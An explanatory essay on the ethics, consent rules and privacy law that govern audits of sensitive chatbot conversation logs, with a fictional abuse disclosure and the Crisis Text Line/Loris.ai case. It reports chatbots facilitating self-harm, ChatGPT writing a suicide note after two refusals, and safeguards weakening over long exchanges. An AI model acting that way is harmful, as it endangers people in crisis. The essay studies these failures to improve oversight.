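# Ethical and privacy constraints on auditing sensitive AI conversation logs

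## What an audit of sensitive conversations examines

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep records of what people type and how the software responds. Some people write about wanting to die, drinking, or a partner who hits them. Examining these records can make the software safer, but it can also expose the users, most of whom never expected another person to read their conversations.

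A conversation log is the stored text of a user's exchange with a chatbot, along with data such as the account, time and location. The deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot and holds or controls the logs, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. An audit systematically examines conversations to find out how the system behaves and what harm it does or prevents. Deployers audit their own logs, and academics sometimes audit logs that users give them.

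A log contains more than the text of a conversation. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with the IP address, browser, device and time of each visit. OpenAI works out a general location from the IP address, and some features collect a precise one from GPS if the user allows it. Users also upload files, photographs and recordings. A user who connects a phone's address book shares details of friends who may never have used ChatGPT.

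Deployers also add material. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records earlier signs of danger that might matter in a later chat. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a stored note about someone's suicidal thoughts can be slightly wrong.

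### The questions

An audit of sensitive conversations tries to establish how often users disclose suicidal thoughts, addiction or abuse, whether the chatbot recognised the disclosure, whether it offered suitable help, and whether its behaviour got worse over a long exchange.

Even counting sensitive messages takes work. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or their families' account, harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to mark which of 28 descriptions fitted each message, given the three messages before it. The model flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers read them all and kept 69. Such messages are far rarer across a whole service. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI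 estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

A chatbot can recognise distress and still fail to help. Moore and colleagues found that when people in their sample sent suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings 66.2% of the time, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. The researchers had sought out people who reported harm, so these rates come from conversations that went badly and are a poor guide to ordinary use.

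What counts as suitable help depends on the danger the user faces. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four language models on 385 questions from survivors whose partners used technology against them. It judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. An auditor who checked only for a sympathetic tone and a hotline number would have passed many of these answers.

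The same gap appears in a log that Laura Reiley, a journalist, shared with NPR after her daughter's suicide. It runs to nearly 1,800 pages, and MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that most of it concerned recipes, job applications and other everyday matters. When the daughter disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT responded to them directly, told her to seek professional support and gave the number of the US crisis line. Those responses would pass a simple checklist, but Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, faulted the chatbot for never exploring why the daughter would not tell her therapist.

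That log also shows ChatGPT refusing twice to write a suicide note, then writing one on the third request. No single message would reveal such a pattern, so an auditor has to follow the whole conversation to find it. Label-by-label analysis with a window of a few messages can easily miss it.

Researchers can look for the same weakness without reading real users' logs. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 150 simulated conversations with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times, and the researchers counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped recommending it. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. Simulation lets researchers hold the user's behaviour constant, but it doesn't show what real users do.

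An audit's result depends heavily on which conversations it includes. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations (*OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, THE Journal, 2025). That October it estimated over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A system that answers safely 95% of the time cannot improve by half, so the two figures must come from different tests.

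### An invented disclosure

Suppose that a woman opens a chatbot at one in the morning and writes this:

"My name is Joanne Pruitt. I'm 41 and I teach fourth grade in Harlow Falls. My husband Craig coaches wrestling at the high school. Last night he pinned me against the kitchen wall and our son saw it. He's nine and he's deaf. Craig goes through my phone. What can I do?"

The chatbot answers kindly and gives her a hotline number. It doesn't warn her that Craig may read the conversation. Forty messages later, it helps her write him an apology.

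Joanne, her family and her town are fictional, but her situation is common. About one in three women worldwide have experienced physical or sexual violence, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026). The case is valuable to an auditor because the chatbot recognised the abuse, gave incomplete help and then gave worse responses, but the details that make the case informative could also help identify Joanne.

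Her full name and the email address on her account are direct identifiers, details that can each identify her alone. Her age, town and job are quasi-identifiers, which can identify her only in combination. Many women are 41 and many people teach fourth grade, but Harlow Falls may have four fourth-grade teachers, and only one has a deaf son and a husband who coaches wrestling.

If the deployer deletes the names and the email address, the log becomes de-identified. *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for any process of removing the association between identifying data and the person. The word describes what the deployer did to the data and doesn't guarantee that the writer is anonymous, since any parent at Joanne's school would still know who wrote the message.

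Anonymity is the stricter legal standard. It requires that nobody could reasonably trace the data to any person. To meet it, the deployer would probably have to remove the town, the job, the wrestling team and the boy's deafness. An auditor could then no longer check whether the chatbot's suggestions took a disabled child into account.

An aggregate result describes a group of conversations without including the messages. It might state that 400 conversations in one month mentioned violence by a partner, and that in 240 of them the chatbot gave no warning about a shared or searched phone. Joanne's conversation is one of the 240. The deployer can learn what to fix from these figures, which reveal nothing about Harlow Falls.

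### What people disclose

Real users disclose such details often enough for researchers to count them. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs), examines conversations that users had made public, perhaps without realising how widely others could see them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a web link to a chat. Search engines had indexed many of these links, and web archives had saved them. The researchers collected 102,627 conversations in August 2025 and analysed 100,342, of which 87,035 came from ChatGPT.

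The researchers discarded the chatbots' replies and kept what users typed. Pattern-matching software first replaced fixed-format items, such as phone numbers and email addresses, with coded placeholders. The researchers then used a language model on their own machine to look for details that patterns miss, such as an illness or an employer, using a list of 44 types. The model scored each disclosure for sensitivity, for how directly it identified someone, and for whether it gave the actual detail or only mentioned the subject.

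The model found private details in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Location accounted for 39% of the disclosures, profile details such as names, jobs and family for 25%, and health for 3.6%. About three quarters of the disclosures ranked as low risk and 2.6% as critical, a class that includes real health information and real details about minors. If Joanne had shared a link to her chat, what she wrote about her son would have ranked as critical.

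Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because people had considered these chats fit to share. Their accuracy check suggests a larger undercount. Three privacy experts read a sample of 200 conversations and confirmed 69 of the 83 that the model had flagged, but they also found private details in 31 of the 117 it had cleared. If those 117 resemble the cleared conversations in the full collection, the true share of conversations with private details is nearer 30% than 8%. The ranking of categories is also unreliable. In the sample, the model reported location about twice as often as the experts did and profile details little more than half as often, so a human count might well have put profile details first.

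Among the 2,036 conversations long enough for the researchers to split into pieces, 20% contained private details, and 60% of those disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. People may grow more trusting as they go on, or they may be working on problems that need more background. The researchers say their data cannot separate these explanations. Either way, auditors face a conflict between safety and privacy. OpenAI has admitted that safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the logs most worth examining for safety are also likely to reveal the most about the person.

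The PoPETs study measured exposure but not chatbots' conduct, which cannot be judged without their replies. An audit needs both the users' messages and the chatbots' replies.

### Who has something at stake

Joanne has the most to lose, because if Craig learned what she wrote, she could be in more danger than before she asked. *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), warns survivors that most AI tools store what users tell them and sometimes share it. Stephanie Love-Patterson, NNEDV's president, adds in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* that someone could use the logs against survivors in court.

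Craig and the boy are in the log too, and neither accepted any terms of service. The log contains an accusation against Craig that he doesn't know about and cannot answer. Details of the boy's disability and home life are now in a company's records. Other children are users themselves. OpenAI says its services are not for children under 13, and it lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts about serious safety concerns.

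The deployer wants to find failures before they hurt someone, but has reason to worry about what it finds. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Plaintiffs in such cases would ask for documents like an internal report on a known failure.

Regulators need evidence that safeguards work, but they may not get enough of it. California's law on companion chatbots (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) requires operators to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The reports must exclude identifiers and personal information, which protects users. But a count of referrals omits every disclosure the chatbot missed, so a system that recognised fewer people in danger would produce a lower count. Daily Journal's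 *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based methods without specifying which.

Future users stand to gain the most. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 changes reduced by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its own standards for suicide and self-harm. The company learned from the conversations of earlier users, who carried the privacy risk, and the improvement may have come too late for them.

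### Monitoring and auditing

Deployers also monitor conversations live so they can act at once when a user is in danger. They use audits to learn about the system.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one form of monitoring. An adult user names a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If automated software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the company holds the contact's name and email address or phone number, even if that person has never used its products.

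Monitoring has to identify people so that someone can reach them, and it has to be right about each person. A false alert leads a friend to believe that someone is suicidal when they aren't, and a missed alert leaves a person without help. Auditors can tolerate some errors of both kinds if they know roughly how many there are. They can also wait for weeks, work from a sample and answer most of their questions without names.

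Monitoring and auditing overlap in practice, since a later audit can use the flags and reviewers' decisions that monitoring produces. They can still fail the same person in different ways. Trusted Contact covers suicide and self-harm, so Joanne's first message would not trigger it. If she later wrote that she wanted to die, and she had earlier chosen her husband, Craig, as her contact, the alert would go to him. An audit of de-identified logs might find her conversation a month later and correctly count the missing warning, but the auditor could not contact her. The deployer could keep a key linking each record to its account so that a reviewer who found someone in danger could contact them, but as long as that key exists, the deployer can trace every record in the audit to a person.

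## Consent and ethics review for conversations collected for another purpose

Joanne accepted the deployer's terms of service when she opened her account, but she did not agree to let anyone study what she would later write about her husband. Auditing her conversation is a secondary use of the data, because the deployer collected it for another purpose. American universities and hospitals have long faced the same problem with old medical records and have a settled procedure for deciding when such a use needs the person's permission.

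The procedure comes from the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with people. Federal agencies adopted it in 1991 and overhauled it in 2017, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) treats the 2017 version as current. The rule relies on institutional review boards (IRBs), committees of at least five people that must include a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Other countries usually call them research ethics committees.

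The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Suppose a university team with a federal grant obtains 10,000 conversations in which users talked about suicide, and wants to know how often the chatbot missed the danger. The university's institutional review board (IRB) would have to settle several questions before anyone asked users for permission.

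### Research or quality assurance

The IRB first decides whether the audit is research. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It has no separate exclusion for quality assurance, the checking that an organisation does on its own service, so whether an audit counts as research depends on this definition. A university team is doing research if it counts the disclosures of suicidal thoughts that chatbots miss in order to show how chatbots respond to suicidal people, whereas a deployer that uses the same counts to repair its own chatbot is seeking knowledge about one product.

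Whether an audit counts as research under the Common Rule depends more on what it is designed to do than on what it is called, and many audits both improve a product and produce general knowledge. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning came out of work on its own product, but outsiders can also learn from it how often people disclose such things to a chatbot. If a federally funded hospital produced a similar estimate for its own chatbot, its IRB could reasonably classify the work as research or as product improvement, and the rule would require no outside review for product improvement.

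The rule's definition of research also excludes public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, orders or authorises, including tracking injuries from consumer products. A state health department could probably order deployers to count suicidal disclosures without the count being classed as research.

### Identifiable and private information

If the audit is research, the IRB next decides whether it involves a human subject. For stored logs, that means a living individual about whom the investigator obtains identifiable private information. Users who have died are therefore not human subjects, and the rule gives their logs less protection. For example, Laura Reiley's daughter is not a human subject in the log that Reiley shared with NPR after her daughter's suicide, though friends and relatives who appear in it may be.

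Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public. The rule gives a medical record as its example, and Joanne's message easily meets this definition.

It is unclear whether the teacher's message is identifiable, because the test is whether the investigator can "readily" ascertain who she is, and the rule doesn't define "readily." People at her school would recognize her without the name, but a researcher three states away would have to look up who teaches fourth grade in Harlow Falls. Under limited conditions, according to HHS guidance (2018), research does not involve human subjects if it uses only coded data, in which a number replaces each name and somebody keeps the key. The university team's research might therefore not involve human subjects, even though the deployer could identify everyone in the data.

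If the data are found not to be identifiable, the rule does not apply to the study and so requires neither IRB approval nor consent. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators find the rule's definition of "identifiable" too weak now that AI makes re-identification easier. The rule requires agencies to re-examine the term's meaning at least every four years.

### The exemption for secondary research

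Research on identifiable logs can still be exempt under paragraph 46.104(d)(4). One part of the exemption covers research using health information that the medical privacy law HIPAA already regulates, which would matter if a hospital ran the chatbot. Another covers federal agencies' research on certain of their own records.

Publicly available information is exempt too, whether or not the writer meant it to be public. This exemption would cover the shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues collected.

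The part of the exemption most useful to an auditor covers investigators who see identifiable information but don't record it in identifiable form. An auditor could read Joanne's full conversation and write down only that a user reported violence by a partner and that the chatbot didn't warn that the phone might be searched. If the notes also mentioned a teacher in Harlow Falls with a deaf son, the exemption would not apply. The investigator also must not contact or re-identify the people in the logs.

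The team with 10,000 suicide conversations could meet these conditions, and would then not need anyone's consent. But a team member who read a conversation from someone in immediate danger could not trace and warn that person without breaking the conditions. A team that wants to be able to intervene has to say so beforehand and go through a fuller review.

### When an IRB can waive consent

Some questions cannot be answered without users' identities. To learn whether people who received a poor response came back to the chatbot, the team would have to link conversations by account over months. Such a study would probably not be exempt, so the team would have to obtain consent or persuade its IRB that the study meets the five conditions for a waiver in paragraph 46.116(f).

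The research must involve no more than minimal risk, which the rule defines by comparison with the harm and discomfort of daily life or of routine examinations. The danger to Joanne comes from a leak of her log, not from researchers reading it. A leak is unlikely in a well-secured study but could be catastrophic for her. The definition covers both the probability and the magnitude of harm, so the IRB has to judge a small chance of a very bad outcome, and two boards could reasonably disagree.

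The team must also show that it could not practicably do the research without the waiver or without identifiable data. The requirement about identifiable data is strict for audits. Counting missed disclosures doesn't require names, so a team that only wanted the count could not use a waiver to get them. The waiver must not adversely affect users' rights and welfare, and where appropriate, the team must give users more information afterwards. Writing to each suicidal user to say that researchers had read the conversation could cause fresh distress, so a public notice would often be better.

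The 2017 revision of the Common Rule created broad consent, by which a person agrees in advance to future studies of a general kind. If someone refuses broad consent, no IRB can later waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable data. This gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent, since they can still apply for a waiver if they never asked.

The rule may soon change. An HHS notice describes a coming proposal to cut administrative work and "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities", as quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), an opinion newsletter hostile to the plan. HHS had not published the proposal's text as of 20 September 2026. If the final rule follows the notice, the protections for suicidal people's messages will depend largely on whether an IRB regards reading them as high-risk.

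### Companies outside the rule

A deployer that audits its own logs with its own money generally falls outside the Common Rule, but the rule covers private companies that take federal money for research. Food and Drug Administration rules also apply to studies of medical products that the agency regulates, which could include a chatbot sold as a treatment. Other companies may have duties under privacy law, but the Common Rule does not restrict their choice of ethics review.

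Eysenbach (2025) points out that many organizations have no institutional review board (IRB) of their own, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* editorial *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. These organizations can appoint outside experts to an ethics committee, require academic partners to get approval from their own universities, or voluntarily submit internal research to an IRB. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, has tried all three.

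### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is a free, 24-hour service through which people in crisis text with trained volunteers. Its transcripts are of conversations between people, but they raise the same question about consent as chatbot logs, because the people who texted in wanted help and were not thinking about research. By January 2018, the service had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people.

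In 2016, Crisis Text Line set up a pilot to let academics study its transcripts. Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019) describe the pilot in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped write the policies and review proposals. More than 100 teams applied, and the organisation accepted 20. Each team needed approval from its university's IRB and a data agreement that the university also signed. Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses and social media handles, and blurred other risky details such as the name of a texter's university. Researchers worked on remote machines that blocked copying and export, and each team saw only the variables it needed. Staff read manuscripts before submission to catch breaches of confidentiality and language that might stigmatise a group.

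These precautions were serious and expensive. The pilot cost about $900,000, and maintenance cost at least as much as the initial development. The organisation closed the scheme and switched to working with a few trusted partners and researchers in residence.

Crisis Text Line's website had promised that nobody would use the data commercially: "Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, traces what happened to that promise through archived web pages, emails and public records. Tim Reierson had volunteered for the service, so his own messages are in the data. By 29 July 2017 the promise had disappeared from the site. On 3 August the organisation told its ethics committee that the pilot's data system would close at the end of September. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on 16 November, and in January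 2018 it received a licence to use de-identified crisis transcripts to develop customer service software. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organisations.

A year later Pisani and colleagues published their account of the pilot as a guide for other companies. They reported that Crisis Text Line had considered and rejected a separate company for sharing data with researchers, but they did not mention Loris.ai.

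Reierson wrote an open letter to the journal in November 2021, and Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line defended itself the next day by citing the 2019 paper, though the paper dealt only with noncommercial research. A member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Within three days of the Politico story, Crisis Text Line had ended the data sharing and asked Loris.ai to delete the data it held.

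The published exchange came almost three years later. Reierson argued that texters had never given informed consent, that the volunteers were research subjects too, and that the paper hardly dealt with children. He also listed undeclared ties between the authors and the organisation.

Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Authors' Reply*, stood by their guidelines. They conceded that the terms of service could have been simpler, and wrote that nobody on the data advisory board had known of Loris.ai, which they considered outside the scope of their paper. They denied that unpaid advisory work was a conflict of interest. The journal found no intent to deceive but disagreed with them about the conflict of interest. Its *Correction* (2024) lists the undeclared ties: one author had been on the staff, two on the clinical advisory board, and seven on the ethics committee whose work the paper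 described.

In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, the organisation's chief executive, Dena Trujillo (2025), states that it never sold personally identifiable information and made no financial gain from sharing data with Loris.ai. Trujillo adds that Loris.ai had no access to the data after early 2020 and was founded months after the pilot ended. By Reierson's dates, though, only about seven weeks separated the planned closure of the data system from the founding of Loris.ai.

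Eysenbach, writing for the journal, is too generous in praising Crisis Text Line's ethics committee as exemplary and in treating Loris.ai as a separate debate that leaves the 2019 guidelines intact. Eysenbach writes that an ethics board must be independent, but the committee's chair was Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist, and the organisation's executives had the final say on its recommendations. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee could judge only the proposals it received, and the organisation made its most controversial decision about the data without consulting it.

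A university IRB might not have stopped Crisis Text Line from licensing its conversations to Loris.ai. Loris.ai wanted de-identified text to build a product, which is arguably neither research nor a study of human subjects under the Common Rule. The written promise on Crisis Text Line's website was the only safeguard that clearly covered commercial use, and the organisation could delete it.

### Terms of service and informed consent

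Crisis Text Line sent every texter a link to its terms before the conversation began. The terms disclosed that the organisation shared information about conversations with researchers, typically when the results would improve the service. According to Reierson, the terms also gave the organisation broad control of the data for any purpose.

Informed consent under the Common Rule requires much more. The investigator must state that the study is research, explain its purpose, length, procedures, risks and benefits, and say whom to contact with questions. The most important information must come first. People must have enough opportunity to think the decision over, and they must not lose anything they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse.

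A link to the terms in a text message cannot secure informed consent from someone who is thinking of suicide. Danah Boyd, who once chaired Crisis Text Line's board, admitted in a 2022 post quoted by Eysenbach that although the terms might permit research as a matter of contract, "I knew darn straight that no one would read it". Trujillo writes that texters must consent to the privacy policy to use the service. Someone who refuses therefore goes without its help, a penalty that the Common Rule forbids.

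Pisani and colleagues' main defence is that IRBs supplied the protection that the terms did not. This is fair for the pilot, since every team needed IRB approval. But they also note that IRBs often decide that analysing data without identifying information is not human subjects research. An IRB that decides this has no reason to ask whether the texters consented. In such cases, the terms and the IRB each depend on the other to protect the user, even though nobody reads the terms and the IRB has found nothing to review.

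### Auditing without individual consent

The best argument for going ahead without consent is that it could help the next person in crisis. A chatbot that mishandles suicidal messages will go on doing so until someone notices, and the people it fails are poorly placed to complain. Boyd recalled that questions about how to support texters kept arising from Crisis Text Line's data, and that its staff lacked the resources to answer them. The organisation was already learning from old conversations. In a 2015 talk, Lublin described software that recognised likely problems from a texter's words and prompted the counsellor with suitable questions or the addresses of nearby drug clinics.

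Asking every user for consent is also impractical. Some have closed their accounts or died, and for others the request itself is dangerous. If the deployer wrote to Joanne about her conversation on domestic violence, for example, her husband Craig might read the message before she did.

The people who agree will also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,500 users disclose suicidal plans and the chatbot fails 300 of them, a failure rate of 20%. If 10% of the users it served well agree to an audit, but only 2% of those it failed do, the auditor sees 120 good responses and 6 bad ones and reports a failure rate below 5%. An opt-in sample can also overstate the failure rate, as Moore and colleagues' sample of people who reported harm does. Without some knowledge of the people who did not take part, an auditor cannot tell whether the sample overstates or understates the rate.

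People in crisis are badly placed to protect their own interests. They write things they would tell nobody else, when they are least likely to think about data policies. The usual defence of auditing without consent is that an ethics board weighs the risks for them, so the audit doesn't rely on their judgement. That works if the board has the power to refuse. In a company without such a board, the people who want the data also decide whether the risk to users is acceptable.

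Users also expect confidentiality, and may stop confiding if they lose it. Eysenbach suggests that people may have adjusted their expectations of privacy now that AI companies collect so much of what appears online. Even if they have, getting used to a practice is different from agreeing to it. Eysenbach also cites a survey experiment in 12 European countries, which found that people distrust commercial uses of health data more than research uses. A deployer's safety audit resembles both research and commercial use, since it protects users and improves a product that the company sells.

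The hardest objection to meet is that some users have little choice. Someone with no therapist and nobody to call at one in the morning cannot easily refuse the terms and go elsewhere. Answers to Crisis Text Line's optional surveys suggest that two thirds of texters have no access to professional mental health support. Defenders of auditing can rightly say that users with no alternative have the most to gain from a safer chatbot, but that supports only the audit, not any other use of the same logs. The Loris.ai affair suggests that people object most when an organisation collects messages in the name of care and then uses them for something else.

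Overall, the case for auditing is stronger, provided the conversations are used only for the audit. The benefit is large, an opt-in sample can be badly misleading, and most of the questions can be answered without knowing who the users are. But auditors should do more than de-identify the data. Eysenbach summarises a 2024 paper that makes this argument about digital mental health data, written by Herington, Li and Pisani, the last of whom also co-wrote the disputed guidelines. The paper calls for research that has social value, shares its burdens fairly, is open about how it uses data, lets people withdraw, gives those affected a say in the design, and reports its results responsibly.

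### Notice, opt-out, opt-in and asking later

The weakest way for deployers to involve users is notice, which tells people about the audit but leaves them no choice except whether to use the service. Notice keeps the sample complete because users cannot opt out of the audit alone. A sentence beside the text box saying that the company checks conversations for safety would inform users better than a clause in the terms of service, though some people would then share less.

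Opt-out includes everyone who doesn't object. The bias is usually small because few people change a default setting. In the example above, where the true failure rate is 20%, suppose that 2% of the 1,500 users opt out. The auditor would report a failure rate of 18.4% if the chatbot had failed all 30 of them, and 20.4% if it had served all of them well. However, an opt-out that hardly anyone can find amounts to notice alone. People must also be able to opt out without penalty, so a deployer that withheld crisis features from those who did would be repeating the fault in Crisis Text Line's terms.

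Opt-in consent best respects the user's choice, but it also distorts the sample most. It suits uses that go well beyond checking the system, such as giving identifiable transcripts to outside researchers. Some studies rely on logs that users donate for the purpose. A deployer could also ask users to opt in when they sign up, when they would be calmer than during a crisis but would not know what their conversations would later contain.

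Asking for consent after the crisis solves that problem, because the person knows what the log says and is in a better state to think about it. The deployer would have to choose the moment carefully and put the request inside the account, so that a notification wouldn't reveal the subject. Even then, Craig might see it. People who died or stopped using the chatbot would never answer, and they may include the people it served worst.

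For a routine safety audit, a visible notice with a free and easy opt-out gives users some control and keeps the results usable, as long as someone independent also reviews the plan. Sharing identifiable logs outside the company should require opt-in consent, as should any commercial use beyond the service itself. A deployer that wants to use a full conversation for staff training or publication should ask the user for permission afterwards, when contacting them is safe.

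### Withdrawal, children and people mentioned by users

A person who consents to research under the Common Rule can withdraw at any time without penalty. Crisis Text Line lets texters ask it to delete their conversations and contact details by sending the word DELETE, though they have to know about this option to use it. Once an auditor has destroyed the key linking accounts to records, nobody can find a particular person's record to remove it, and any published count that includes that person will not change. Keeping the key preserves people's right to withdraw but also keeps them identifiable. A sensible compromise is to set a date for destroying the key and tell users that they can withdraw until then.

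Withdrawal is harder still once the data have left the organisation, and deleting transcripts doesn't undo what a company has already learned from them. Crisis Text Line had Loris.ai return or delete its transcripts in 2022, about four years after licensing them.

A separate part of the federal regulations gives children extra protection, ordinarily requiring a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The exemption for secondary research still applies to children, so a team that records nothing identifiable can study a 14-year-old's suicidal messages without asking anyone. When the exemption doesn't apply, seeking permission can be harmful, because a letter to the parents of a teenager who has described abuse at home might go to the abuser. The regulations let an IRB waive parental permission when requiring it would not reasonably protect the child, giving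 neglected and abused children as the example, but the IRB must put another safeguard in place. Companies not covered by the regulations have no such procedure unless they adopt one. They may not know which users are children, so an audit of suicide conversations should assume that some are.

Craig and the boy never used the chatbot, but they would probably be human subjects alongside Joanne in a federally funded study of the full log, because the Common Rule's definition covers any living person about whom an investigator obtains identifiable private information. The same reasoning supports Reierson's claim about the volunteers, whose words make up half of each crisis conversation. According to Trujillo, the volunteers at least had to accept a policy that disclosed data sharing with researchers.

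Joanne cannot consent on Craig's behalf, and asking him would reveal what she wrote. Opt-in therefore doesn't solve the problem even when the user agrees. Auditors can protect people like Craig and the boy only by recording as little about them as the audit question allows and making sure nobody could recognise the family from what remains.

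## Privacy law and the point at which data counts as anonymous

Which laws apply to an auditor's records also depends on how easily someone could recognise Joanne's family from them. In the European Union, anyone who holds data about an identifiable person needs a legal ground for using it, must tell the person about the use, and must usually respond to requests for a copy or for deletion. These duties don't apply to anonymous data, which an auditor can keep forever or publish. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of removing identifying details as legal rather than technical.

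Deployers therefore have a reason to call their logs anonymous too soon, which can be expensive. Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymous data that was not anonymous, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

American law has no single equivalent. A conversation about addiction may have strict federal protection or very little, depending on who runs the chatbot.

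### Health data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out six legal grounds for using personal data. The most likely one for a safety audit is legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, finalised its guidance on this ground in November 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026) require a deployer to meet three conditions and document its reasoning before it starts.

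The deployer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as finding out whether its chatbot misses suicidal messages. It must also need the personal data, so it cannot use this ground if simulated users or group counts would answer the question just as well. Finally, users' interests must not outweigh the deployer's. That balance depends partly on whether users could reasonably have expected the audit.

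Health information is one of the GDPR's "special categories" of data. Article 9 forbids its use unless an exemption applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exemptions. Suicidal thoughts and addiction are clearly health information. Violence by a partner is not necessarily health information, but Joanne also wrote that her son is deaf. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cites a Court of Justice ruling against Meta that if a dataset mixes special-category data with other data and nobody can process the two separately, the stricter rules apply to the whole dataset. The mention of her son's deafness could therefore bring the entire conversation under Article 9.

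Explicit consent is one exemption, but relying on people to opt in distorts the sample. Another exemption covers scientific research that EU or national law authorises. In draft guidelines from April 2026, the EDPB (2026) says researchers can ask for explicit consent if no such law permits their study of health data. This consent can be broad, covering an area of research, or dynamic, letting people decide on each project as it arises.

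The draft would also make secondary use easier. According to dig.watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the Board presumes that research is compatible with an organisation's original purpose for collecting the data. The original legal ground must still suit the research.

It is less clear whether a deployer's safety audit counts as research. The EDPB's draft guidelines list six factors, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a drug company's clinical trial can qualify but a retailer's analysis of its sales cannot. By that comparison, an audit with a written method and published results seems more likely to qualify than a weekly report for the product team. Deployers must also specify an area of research, rather than keep logs for research in general, and explain how they intend to use the data, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines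 for use of personal data for scientific research*.

### When data stops being personal

A deployer can avoid most of these restrictions by anonymising the data before auditing it. The EDPB treats anonymisation as a use of personal data that needs its own legal ground and, for health data, an Article 9 exemption. The deployer can presume that its existing ground and exemption carry over if the anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. Auditing an answer given to Joanne is arguably a different purpose from answering her, so the presumption may not apply.

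The Board wrote its draft after a court case about a failed bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had never told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

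In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that the same coded dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) write in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that organisations then interpreted the judgment differently and struggled to apply it.

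The ruling gives outside researchers an advantage over a deployer's own staff. If the deployer removes the names from its logs and sends the logs to an independent university team, they may be anonymous for the team. They remain personal data for the deployer, which can match them to the originals. If the deployer instead hires a contractor to audit the logs on its instructions, the EDPB judges the contractor's copy from the deployer's position, so that copy is personal data too.

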